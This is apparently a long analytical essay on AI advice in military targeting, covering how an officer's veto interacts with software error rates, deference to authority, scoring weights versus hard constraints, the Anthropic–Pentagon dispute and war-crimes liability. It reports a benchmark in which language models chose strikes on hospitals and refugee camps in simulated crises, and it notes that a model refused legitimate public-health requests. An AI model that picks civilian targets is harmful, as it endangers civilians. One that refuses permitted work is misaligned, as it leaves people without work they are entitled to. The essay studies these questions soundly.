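Critics doubt that the benefits are real. Article 36, a campaign group, argues that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation, and Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* also finds a gap between claims of precision and practice. If software lets the force sort 10,000 men instead of 1,000 at the same 90% accuracy, the force will attack 500 civilians, over three times as many as the slower officers did. The argument for deference only works if the force would have judged the same men without the machine.

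### When the officer and the machine disagree

The force could also attack only when the officer and the software agree. The table assumes their errors are independent, meaning the officer is no more likely than usual to be wrong about the men the software gets wrong.

| Who decides | Fighters attacked | Civilians attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 350 | 150 |
| Software alone | 450 | 50 |
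| Both must agree | 315 | 15 |

Giving the officer a veto spares 35 civilians and lets 135 fighters go. So the argument for deference is right that officers shouldn't replace the software's judgment with their own, but an officer who is less accurate than the software can still protect civilians by acting as a second check.

Those 170 men are the ones whom the software labels fighters and the officer believes to be civilians. The probability that one of them is a fighter is

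(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 79%

If both judge a man to be a fighter, the probability that he is one is 0.63 / 0.66, or about 95%. This figure and the 79% assume an even split between fighters and civilians. If only 3% of the men were fighters, the 79% would fall to about 11%.

The machine is probably right in this dispute, but whether to strike depends on how certain the attacker has to be. The law sets no figure. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* predicts that forces using AI will have to choose one, which could vary with the situation. It gives 80% as an example and 50% as the minimum. If the force requires 80% certainty, striking the disputed man is wrong even though he is probably a fighter.

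One way to choose the figure is to ask how much worse it is to kill a civilian by mistake than to let a fighter go. If it is *k* times worse, the force should strike only when the probability that the target is a fighter is above *k*/(*k* + 1). A probability of 79% is enough only if *k* is below about 3.9. For a man asleep at home who can be watched for another week, *k* should be much higher. If a rocket crew is about to fire on a town, letting it go could cause dozens of deaths, and *k* may be below 1. An officer who held fire in that case on a hunch, when such hunches are right 70% of the time, would be making a serious mistake.

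Some philosophers think the officer should ignore the hunch. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, traces this view to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. They argue that if an authority reliably outperforms you, you should replace your own reasons with its verdict, because mixing the two will make you less accurate. In the example, this holds for yes-or-no answers, since following the software sorts 900 of the 1,000 men correctly and no way of combining the two opinions does better. But an officer who follows only the software treats every flagged man as 90% likely to be a fighter, when the figure is 95% for some and 79% for others. If the force requires 80%, ignoring that difference puts 35 civilians on the strike list.

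Lange also rejects full replacement and treats the machine's output as one reason to weigh alongside the user's own. He thinks users should defer to the system unless the question lies outside its tested domain, it shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. That default is too strong for targeting. The officer in the example may meet none of these conditions, because the officer is less reliable than the software and has nothing new to add. Even so, the officer's doubt lowers the probability from 90% to 79%.

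### When they make the same mistakes

Officers and software often won't err independently, since both may rely on the same blurred video. The next table keeps their accuracy at 70% and 90% and changes only how often both are wrong about the same man.

| Both wrong about the same man | Chance he is a fighter if only the software thinks so | Chance if both think so |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (they never share a mistake) | 75% | 100% |
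| 3% (independent errors) | 79% | 95% |
| 6% | 86% | 92% |
| 10% (the officer shares every software mistake) | 100% | 88% |

The more the officer's and the software's mistakes overlap, the less their agreement shows that they are right, and the more likely the software is to be right when they disagree. In the last row, the officer's veto lets 100 fighters go and spares no civilians, so Heller's view of human review would be correct. A force can find out which row it is in by testing officers and software on the same past cases, where the answers are known, and counting the mistakes they share.

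Shared assumptions can have the same effect as shared video. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl describes software that looks for threats in the way people walk or behave. It may flag a disabled civilian as a threat because their way of moving was missing from its training data, and a reviewer with the same idea of what a threat looks like probably won't notice the error.

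People can reinforce each other's mistakes without any software. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. If the intercepts had led everyone to expect the enemy, the later reports were weaker evidence than they seemed. Ramos thinks that AI might have helped by flagging contradictions, but that a person should still decide.

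### Can the law require a force to consult the machine?

Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians. Heller argues that this clause would require a state to use an autonomous weapon instead of soldiers if doing so could reduce civilian casualties. Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings and a critic of such weapons, wrote in 2013 that there might be an obligation to use them if they complied better with the law. A duty to consult software that only advises is easier to defend, because the officer can still reject its advice.

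Other readings of the law support such a duty. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (2025) argues that constant care includes systemic efforts to reduce harm, and that armed forces need better technology, including AI, for those efforts. Wolf treats the choice between human and AI-assisted classification as itself a precaution. He also quotes the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which said commanders must direct their forces to "use available technical means to properly identify targets".

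The words "available" and "feasible" limit any such duty. According to Lewis and Sweeney (2025), in *Exercising Cognitive Agency*, most armed forces fighting today's wars do not rely on AI, and it would be a stretch to say they must all buy it. But if a force already runs a system that has tested well in similar terrain, staff who bomb a house without looking at its output are like a commander who has a drone overhead and leaves the screen off. The question remains unsettled, and in 2026 Human Rights Watch was still urging states to discuss how the duty of precautions applies to military AI.

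Even if the duty exists, it only restrains attackers, since Article 57 never requires an attack. It could therefore require an officer to take a "civilian" label seriously, but no duty of precaution can require a strike because the software labels someone a fighter. In the example, a man whom the officer takes for a fighter but the software labels a civilian has only a 21% chance of being a fighter, and striking him would be indefensible in almost any circumstances.

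Lawyers also disagree about whether a human has to make the judgments. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't say a human must carry it out. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which he quotes, holds that the people who plan and decide on attacks must make the judgments, and that decision-support systems must enable them to do so. Lewis and Sweeney tentatively agree that only humans can carry out a state's legal duties in war, and that doing so takes a "conscientious and intentional operation of mind". They leave open how far those humans may rely on AI. It seems reasonable that an officer can meet this standard while accepting a label from a well-tested system as evidence, but not if they accept a verdict of "proportionate" without thinking about the harm.

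### Authority about facts and authority over action

Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives reasons to act. A radiologist who is usually right about tumours gives a patient good reason to believe she has one, but whether she should have surgery also depends on her age, her other illnesses and what she wants from the time she has left. Similarly, a machine that is usually right about who is a fighter gives good reason to believe that a man is one, but whether to strike him also depends on who is near him, what his death would achieve and whether the force could capture him or wait.

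In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the best-known test for practical authority, is that an authority is legitimate if people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority than by acting on those reasons directly. For example, a ship's captain has good reason to avoid sandbanks, and a harbour pilot knows where they are, so the captain is more likely to avoid them by following the pilot. The pilot's instruction then replaces the captain's own guesses about the channel.

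Software could pass a version of this test for a narrow factual question, such as whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher. The officer already has reason to spare buses and stop launchers, and testers can count how often the officer and the software each misidentify a vehicle. To pass the test for the decision to strike, the software would have to help the officer comply with every reason that bears on the attack, including the duty not to cause excessive civilian harm. Maven's ranking of aircraft doesn't address most of those reasons.

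Better software could include civilian harm in its ranking, but nobody could show that it identified excessive harm more accurately than an officer, because there are no established correct answers to test it against and even academic experts disagree widely. Testers could still check clear cases, such as whether the software ever recommends killing nine civilians to hit two lookouts. Failing would disqualify the software, but passing wouldn't show that it does better than an officer in hard cases.

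Raz's theory also requires that people can form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises the theory for this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, but the condition makes good sense for software. An officer who has only a manufacturer's accuracy figure from another war cannot tell whether the system would improve decisions in this one, and so has no duty to obey it even if it would improve them.

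Even if a machine does better on average, it doesn't follow that people should set their own reasons aside. *Against Deference to Authority* argues that, even with governments, a habit of obeying with exceptions is likely to lead to better results than treating commands as excluding one's own reasons.

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that research on automated decisions has paid little attention to what entitles the people who control the systems to make those decisions. If a contractor's engineer decided how heavily civilian deaths count in a ranking, an officer who follows the ranking is applying the engineer's values. The system's accuracy in recognising vehicles does not give the engineer the right to decide how much danger civilians must bear.

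### Reasons, moral judgment and dignity

Suppose an attack kills a civilian and his father asks why. An officer who followed the label can answer only that the software flagged the man's son and is usually right. A defender of deference could fairly reply that armies rarely explain themselves, and that a 90% record is a better reason than a tired officer's impression. But the officer would have to give the same answer about every man on the list, including all 50 civilians, and it gives the father nothing to dispute. If the officer instead says "We saw him carry a launcher out of the shed at six", the father may be able to show that it was a water pipe.

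Another objection concerns moral testimony, or accepting a moral conclusion on someone else's word. Most people will accept a stranger's word that a bridge is closed, but it is more troubling to kill someone because a stranger called it justified, without understanding why. Heyns held that a human should decide afresh each time whether to use force, because a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision.

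Heller answers that machines don't decide anything, since they carry out rules that people gave them. When a machine advises an officer, this answer partly supports the objection. If the moral judgment lies in the rules, the officer is relying on the judgment of programmers who knew nothing about the particular street or family. Heller points out that the programmers had more time to think, which is a good reason to let them set general limits and test error rates in advance, but they couldn't have weighed what a particular attack would gain.

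A total ban on moral deference would also go too far. The philosopher Robert Wolff held that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy, a position that Gur (2024) compares with Raz's in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*. Taken strictly, Wolff's view would rule out obeying a general as well as following a machine. A young officer may well act better by listening to an experienced legal adviser. But the officer can ask the adviser what would change the advice, and has probably seen how the adviser handled other cases.

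The dignity objection is that killing someone on a machine's recommendation treats a person as a data point. Heller replies that this describes most modern war. The crew of a bomber at 25,000 feet doesn't know its victims either, and drone operators have killed men whose behaviour matched a pattern without knowing their names. He adds that many people would rather face an accurate machine than an inaccurate soldier. But some people would refuse such weapons even if they saved civilians, and Heller concedes that there is "no way to rebut such arguments".

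His comparison shows that critics of machine killing should also object to some older practices, and some gladly would. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) link systematic killing to some of the darkest episodes in history and object that people now present it as desirable in war. In their reply to Heller, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) reject comparing humans with machines as unproductive. That goes too far, because the 100 additional civilians in the first example have dignity too. Accuracy and respect for the individual conflict only when the officer's review does nothing to reduce mistakes or takes time that others need to survive. When errors are independent, an officer who looks at each man as an individual also spares 35 civilians.

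Finally, Lange warns that experts who keep deferring to the machine may lose the ability to challenge it. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) raises a similar concern about moral skill, drawing on the psychologist Herbert Kelman's work on how routine and dehumanisation make violence easier. A targeting officer's skill matters most when the software fails, so losing it could do more harm than losing a skill like navigating by the stars, which few sailors now need.

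Losing that skill would also make the case for deference look stronger than it is. If officers fall out of practice and their accuracy drops from 70% to 55%, the chance that a disputed man is a fighter rises from 79% to 88%. A force that requires 80% certainty would now strike him, even though the software would be no more accurate than before.

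## When should a person depart from the advice that scores best?

Even when software has identified a target correctly, a person should reject its best-scoring advice if they know a relevant fact that the software lacks, if the score omits something important or gives it the wrong weight, or if the option breaks a rule that no score can outweigh. A person may also have orders not to carry out an attack that the law allows, or may believe that the attack would be wrong.

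### How one weight or one fact changes the answer

Suppose a rocket launcher stands beside a covered market, and software offers a commander two ways to destroy it. A strike now has a 90% chance of success and would kill 12 civilians on average. A strike tonight, when the market is empty, would kill 2, but the launcher may have moved by then, so the chance of success is 75%. The software scores each option as

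score = chance of success in points − *w* × expected civilian deaths

Striking now scores 90 − 12*w* and waiting scores 75 − 2*w*. The table adds a third option, which a designer could easily leave out.

| *w* (points lost per death) | Strike now | Wait for night | Do not strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 75 | 0 |
| 1 | 78 | 73 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 65 | 0 |
| 40 | −390 | −5 | 0 |

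Striking now scores best when *w* is below 1.5, waiting scores best when *w* is between 1.5 and 37.5, and not striking at all scores best when *w* is above 37.5.

A guaranteed success scores 100 points, so a *w* of 1.5 values the launcher at about 67 civilian lives. If the software recommends striking now, someone has set *w* below 1.5, which values the launcher even more highly. That might be defensible if the launcher is about to fire on a crowded town, but a commander who approves the top-ranked option should know that the ranking depends on this valuation.

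Now suppose the commander has just heard that displaced families will sleep in the market tonight, so waiting would kill 20 people instead of 2. Striking now then beats waiting at every value of *w*, and when *w* is above 7.5 the best choice is not to strike. The commander can reject the advice to wait without disagreeing with the designers about the value of a life. If there is time, the commander should enter the new fact and run the ranking again, because the fact may also affect options that nobody has looked at yet.

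People who override software often have information it lacks, but not always. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) reviews several field studies from business. At the Chinese retailer Alibaba, software chose box sizes without accounting for goods that fold, and warehouse workers fitted some orders into smaller boxes. At a seller of car parts, merchants overrode the software 71% of the time, and profits fell by almost 6%. Their overrides helped with products whose sales were growing, probably because the software had little past data on them, but hurt with products in decline. Business decisions are very different from decisions to use force, but the pattern suggests that an officer who departs from the advice because of a missing fact should be able to name that fact.

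The score itself may also be flawed. The formula above counts deaths but leaves out injuries and damage to the water main that runs under the market and supplies a hospital. It also defines success as destroying this launcher. If the same crew has three more launchers in a garage nearby, a 90% chance of destroying this one may achieve very little.

It is less clear what an approver should do about a weight that seems wrong. If every officer applied their own value of *w*, whether a strike went ahead would depend on who was on shift. A junior officer who thinks the weight is too low should usually take the matter to the commander responsible for it. But the officer can't approve the strike in the meantime if the expected harm seems excessive, since proportionality binds whoever decides on the attack. People's own priorities also aren't always better than those built into the software. Some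 Alibaba workers chose larger boxes than the software recommended, and researchers suspected that the workers were saving themselves packing effort. An officer might likewise reject a good plan because it means more work or a greater risk of blame.

### Why a constraint is not a very large weight

If there is time to verify that the vehicle is a launcher and nobody has done so, the law bars both strikes at any value of *w*. A programmer might try to express this by deducting 1,000 points from any strike on an unverified target. That would often give the right answer, but the system could still recommend a strike if its other points outweighed the deduction.

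At a *w* of 2, striking now scores −934 and waiting to strike scores −929. If "do not strike" is missing from the list, the software will rank waiting first, although the law forbids it. A constraint would remove both strikes and leave the screen empty, so the commander would see that something was wrong.

A valuable enough target can also outweigh a penalty. If the software classifies the vehicle as carrying an enemy general worth 2,000 points, a 90% chance of killing him is worth 1,800, and the strike still scores well after the 1,000-point penalty for the missing check. The programmer could raise the penalty to a million points, but then somebody could enter a more valuable target. This matters because the people who want a strike often supply the estimate of what it would achieve.

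Attaching an infinite penalty to civilian deaths doesn't solve the problem. Almost every attack carries some risk of killing a civilian, so almost every attack would score minus infinity, and the scores would no longer distinguish a reckless strike from a careful one. The law doesn't require zero risk, so a workable constraint has to describe the attacker's conduct and evidence, such as requiring that two independent sources have identified the vehicle within the past hour.

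A rule that calls for two sources still needs a person to apply it. A crew about to fire may be unable to get both, and the law requires only feasible checks. A force can write a stricter rule into its orders, but it must then accept sometimes losing a lawful target.

The obvious objection is that following a rule can do more harm than breaking it. If attacking the market without checking would save 1,000 people, it seems perverse to let them die for the sake of a procedure. The American philosopher Michael Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, defends strict protection for civilians but allows an exception in a "supreme emergency", such as Britain's when it faced a Nazi victory. The law of armed conflict has no such exception, and there is a good reason to keep one out of targeting software. Commanders would very rarely meet real emergencies of this kind, but overestimates of what a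 strike will achieve are common, and an exception based on a large enough estimate would also apply when the estimate was wrong.

### Sparing a lawful target

The simpler reason to decline a lawful attack is that orders prohibit it. If the rules of engagement forbid any strike expected to kill more than five civilians, a pilot can't strike the market now, even if a lawyer would have cleared it. The pilot can ask for permission but can't treat the score as permission.

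Departures based on conscience are harder to judge. Walzer writes about the "naked soldier," an enemy whom a sniper could kill while he takes a bath. He gives five historical cases in which soldiers held their fire because the enemy suddenly seemed human and vulnerable. According to The Past's *War Classics*, these enemies were doing things like bathing, lighting a cigarette or sitting in the spring sun. The law protects none of these men, since they haven't surrendered and aren't wounded, and they will be holding rifles again within minutes.

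Walzer doesn't think a sniper does wrong by firing. In a passage reproduced by The Open University, he describes enemy soldiers as "poor sods, just like me", caught in a war they didn't make, and accepts that each side may try to kill the other. On this view, the sniper may shoot or refrain. The philosopher Larry May goes further, holding that humaneness is the cornerstone of the rules of war and that a soldier who thought more would normally shoot less. He admits that reflection could also stir up a wish for revenge, but expects compassion and other considerations to outweigh it. That expectation is optimistic, and whether it holds probably depends on what the soldier's unit has recently been through.

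Targeting software would rank a bathing enemy soldier highly. He is unarmed, standing still and far from any civilian, so the chance of success is high and the expected civilian harm is zero. The features that make a sniper hesitate to shoot him raise his score. A programmer could hardly fix this by adding a penalty for shooting bathers, because a sniper might also hesitate to shoot a soldier who is lighting a cigarette. The hesitation also depends on seeing the soldier. A drone operator watching live video may feel it, but an officer approving a list of names and risk scores almost certainly won't.

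A sniper who spares an enemy soldier puts comrades at risk, since the soldier may kill one of them tomorrow. Sparing a soldier who is bathing on a quiet front is therefore much easier to defend than sparing a pilot on his way to bomb a town. Refusing to fire also doesn't always spare the target. In one of Walzer's cases, the poet Robert Graves saw a German soldier bathing during the First World War. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed his rifle to a sergeant, who killed the German. An officer who quietly passes a troubling file to a colleague does much the same. If the officer thinks the attack is wrong, and not just unpleasant to carry out, he or she has to object to someone who can stop it.

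### Why declining is usually lawful, and what it can cost

The law of armed conflict consists mostly of prohibitions. Additional Protocol I does require some actions. For example, commanders must prevent and punish violations by their own troops, and forces must protect civilians under their control as far as they can. But it does not require attackers to destroy any particular target, such as a launcher.

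An officer who rejects an AI recommendation to use force seldom breaches the law of armed conflict, even if the officer's reason is poor. But a country's military law may punish someone for refusing an order, and how far the law protects that person depends on the order.

An officer who strikes at once when the software advises waiting needs a verified target, harm that isn't excessive and a good reason for not using the less harmful option. The law requires none of these from an officer who waits when the software advises striking. A force could reasonably require a second signature for overriding the software to strike, and only a note in the log for overriding it to wait.

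But declining the advice can also lead to deaths. Suppose the launcher will fire on a town before nightfall and kill 15 people unless someone destroys it. Striking now would lead to 13.5 expected civilian deaths, the 12 at the market plus a 10% chance of failing to save the 15. Waiting would lead to 17, the 2 from the later strike plus the 15 in the town, because the rockets would land before the strike. A commander who waits because the later strike would kill 2 people instead of 12 has ignored the deaths in the town, which is the same mistake as a designer leaving something out of the score. In this example, striking now leads to fewer expected deaths if the rockets would kill more than about 11 people.

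The number of deaths doesn't settle the question by itself. Many people think it matters morally that the force itself would kill the people at the market, while the enemy would kill those in the town. But the people in the town may be relying on the force to protect them. The commander can count stopping the rockets as part of the military advantage, but still has to judge whether 12 deaths are excessive.

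A delay may also endanger the force's own soldiers, for example if a patrol has to cross the launcher's range this afternoon. Walzer argues that soldiers must accept some extra danger to reduce the danger to civilians, though not unlimited danger. He doesn't specify how much they should take on for a given reduction, and nobody else has found an answer that everyone agrees on. The commander can at least look for a way to make waiting safer for the soldiers, such as sending the patrol by another road.

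An officer may have selfish reasons to wrongly approve a strike or to wrongly decline one. If the strike kills 12 people at the market, an investigator can ask who approved it, but few will ask who decided to wait if the rockets kill 15 people in the town. That gives a cautious officer a reason to decline even when declining is worse. In a headquarters that measures success by the number of targets struck, an officer is instead under pressure to approve.

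### When people follow only part of a plan

Software often recommends a series of steps, and departing from one of them can be worse than following or rejecting the whole plan. Suppose it recommends waiting for night and then using a small missile, which would kill 2 people. The night crew doesn't trust the software. When the crew ignores it, it uses the unit's usual heavy bomb, which would reach the flats behind the market and kill 20. If the crew follows the advice with probability *θ*, then

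score of waiting = 75 − *w* × (2*θ* + 20(1 − *θ*))

When *w* is 3, striking now scores 54. Waiting scores 69 if the crew always follows the advice and 15 if it never does, so waiting is the better advice only if the crew follows it at least 72% of the time.

In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's general model of this problem, people follow the recommended plan with probability *θ* at each step and otherwise do what they did before the software arrived. In one example, the usual route is good and the recommended one is slightly better, but the recommended route passes through an unfamiliar stage where old habits lead to disaster. With their numbers, recommending the better route does more harm than good unless people follow it more than 95% of the time. They also prove that for any level of compliance short of perfect, there are situations where partly following the ideal plan is arbitrarily worse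 than the old practice.

This proof shows that such situations are possible, but not how common they are. In another version of the example, the old habit leads to an even better outcome that the software's plan missed, and a mixture of the two works better than either alone. The model also leaves out people's reasons for departing from the advice. It can represent their departures as random or as the worst possible, but neither description fits an officer who rejects a strike only when children are nearby.

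The researchers propose that software should account for how often people follow its advice when it chooses what to recommend. Alibaba did something similar by changing its advice for orders that workers would probably override, and packing time fell by 4.5%. In targeting, the same method could have an ugly result. If the night crew follows the advice only 60% of the time, the adjusted software would recommend bombing the market now and killing 12 people, because it predicts that the crew will use the wrong bomb later. It would be better for the commander to forbid the crew to use the heavy bomb.

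When a recommendation is adjusted to allow for crews skipping steps, a careful officer who would have carried out every step gets worse advice. The screen should therefore show both the plan that is best if everyone follows it and the plan that is best given how crews usually behave. An officer who departs from one step should ask for a new plan from that point on, since the remaining steps may no longer make sense.

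### Limits inside the software

Designers have long tried to build constraints into military software. In the late 2000s, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. It would sit between the weapon and the program that proposed attacks, and would block any attack that broke a prohibition or that the robot's orders didn't explicitly call for. One test scenario was based on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, when US forces held fire on a gathering of Taliban fighters because it was in a cemetery.

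A similar filter between a ranking program and an officer's screen would block some bad advice without taking up the officer's time. But it would need data showing that the place was a cemetery. A rule against recommending strikes on schools would probably not have saved the school in Minab if the filter had relied on the American target database, which still listed the site as military.

Language models don't come with a filter of this kind. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested how three models behaved without one. Each model acted for countries in an invented crisis in 30 simulations. In each of 14 turns, a country could take three actions from a list of 30. Half of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as ports and power stations, and five on purely civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

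| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.8 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.8 |

The gap between LLaMA and Gemini in average number of civilian strikes is large enough to be meaningful, but GPT-4o's average wasn't statistically distinguishable from either. The strikes the models chose also became more harmful as the crisis went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty figure based on three past attacks of the same type. The average rose from 16.5 deaths per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These figures are too rough to predict real deaths, but they allow a comparison between early and late turns.

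As Drinkall acknowledges, the test may have encouraged the models to choose strikes by offering so many, and no responsible military staff would offer a refugee camp as a target. The models were also playing governments, not advising an officer. No humans played the same game, so the results can't show whether officers would have done better. Still, if a model chooses to strike a hospital when nothing forces it to, it has no reliable constraint against doing so.

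The civilian strikes are the easier problem because they were identifiable by name, so a simple rule outside the model could have blocked every one. The dual-use strikes were far more common, and no such rule could separate the lawful ones from the unlawful ones. Whether an attack on a power station is lawful depends on what it supplies and who would lose electricity.

All three models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence about the models that armed forces use in late 2026. A force would need to test its own models, with its own instructions and data. Two of the military AI bills that US senators introduced in May and June 2026 would require tests closer to real use. According to Just Security, Elissa Slotkin's bill would make the military show that AI systems for using force make no more errors than trained human operators, and Adam Schiff's would require testing with a realistic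 civilian presence. Slotkin's bill would add the comparison with human operators that Drinkall's benchmark lacks, although a low error rate would still not show that a model respects every constraint.

### Limits in the supplier's contract

A supplier can also restrict how customers use its model. The best-known attempt led to a dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. From March 2025 the department used versions of Claude designed for national security work. Anthropic's terms for these versions allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

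Contractual limits can do little by themselves. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see directly how the department used the model. The limits also didn't cover most machine advice about force. If Claude had put a building at the top of a list and an officer had approved the strike after five seconds, that would apparently have complied with both limits, because a human made the decision.

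In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept one on autonomous killing, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for it, and one on surveillance, arguing that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. According to a court order reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the company's refusal to authorise the two uses prompted a formal designation on 3 March.

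Within hours of the February announcement, OpenAI said it had a deal to take Anthropic's place on classified networks. According to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), OpenAI said it had sought similar protections and later had to amend its agreements. Scientific American reports that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand and then hastily added limits on surveillance. In either case, the Pentagon could avoid one supplier's terms by signing with another the same day.

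Supporters of the government object to companies setting such limits at all. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier can't embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche, the attorney general, likewise said operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". They are right that voters can't remove a company's directors, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that military decisions belong to the department. But the company couldn't enforce or even monitor its clause, so "veto" is a strong word for it.

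The restrictions on autonomous targeting and mass surveillance rest on different kinds of authority. A company that has tested its model knows a good deal about where it fails, so its warning that Claude can't safely select targets alone is like a crane maker's load limit. Whether the state should be able to conduct mass surveillance of its citizens is a political question that a software company has no special standing to answer. The company may still refuse to sell its product for that purpose, and the government may buy from someone else.

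Training a model to refuse certain requests would give a supplier more power than a contract does, but it could also block legitimate work. In 2025 the general commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A refusal during an air raid would be far more dangerous. A force that relies on a model needs to know beforehand which requests the model will refuse, and to have another way of doing the work.

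Two courts have disagreed about the government's response. On 27 August the California court ruled that it was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, but said the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a case about a designation under a different law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority as saying that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work. In California the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to models already in use.

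On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A bipartisan group of former officials supported the company and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, in DefenseScoop). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. By then the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and moved Claude's intelligence analysis work in Maven to other companies' models, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

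## Who is responsible for acting on bad advice, and may a person refuse?

A person who follows a machine's advice and approves an unlawful attack commits a war crime only if they had a guilty state of mind, and carelessly trusting software is usually not enough. The state they serve can be responsible even if nobody intended harm. Anyone whose job is to approve or reject a recommendation may reject it, but refusing is much riskier once a commander has made the recommendation an order.

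A breach of the law of armed conflict isn't always a crime. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, gives the example of the treaty rule that lets prisoners of war have musical instruments. A camp commander who confiscates a guitar breaks the rule but doesn't commit a war crime. Rona, who helped draft the detailed definitions of crimes for the International Criminal Court (ICC), reports that the drafters deliberately left out the failure to take precautions in attack because they thought the standards were too vague to justify punishment. This is a large omission for people who act on machine advice, because their most likely fault is failing to check it.

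### The operator who approves

Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person can be guilty of a crime if they commit it, order it or help with it. Article 30 adds that, unless a rule provides otherwise, they must act with intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events".

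Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, applies these rules to an armed drone that labels a car as an enemy military vehicle and asks its operator for permission to fire. The operator agrees, and the car turns out to be civilian. To convict the operator of intentionally attacking civilians, prosecutors would have to prove that the operator knew the car was civilian and meant to attack it anyway. An operator who believed the label had neither that knowledge nor that intent. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it negates the mental element of the crime. An honest mistake can qualify even if it is unreasonable, although judges may infer from an absurd belief that the operator is lying.

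Coco reads the ICC's definitions to mean that a person commits the crime of causing excessive civilian harm only if they actually judged that the harm would be excessive. On this reading, an officer who never thought about the harm has a better defence than one who thought about it and went ahead.

The legal scholar Tim McFarland has proposed treating "wilful blindness" as knowledge. An operator who strongly suspected that the car was civilian, and avoided looking in order to deny knowing later, would count as having known. Coco found no ICC ruling that accepts this, and points out that prosecutors might still be unable to prove that the operator intended to attack civilians.

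### Is recklessness enough?

Courts differ on whether recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, is enough for a war crime. Article 85 of Additional Protocol I makes it a war crime to attack civilians "wilfully" if the attack causes death or serious injury. The Red Cross commentary on the protocol counts recklessness as wilful but excludes ordinary negligence, and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed it. But in 2009, judges at the International Criminal Court held in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba that the accused must have been almost certain of the result.

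*Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (Cox, 2021) disputes that the tribunals' judgments establish recklessness as the standard in customary law. Kumar (2026) of Human Rights Watch writes in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that the US military also generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately, but argues that this narrower reading wouldn't protect Americans from international prosecution.

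The table applies three standards to four operators, each of whom approved a strike on someone who turned out to be a civilian. The last column describes an offence that a state could create in its own law.

| What the operator did | Guilty under the ICC's usual standard? | Guilty if recklessness is enough? | Guilty if negligence is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the person was a civilian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
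| Knew that one label in ten was wrong, had time to look, and didn't | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Assumed the software was never wrong, and didn't look | No | No | Yes, if a reasonable operator would have known better |
| Checked everything feasible and was still mistaken | No | No | No |

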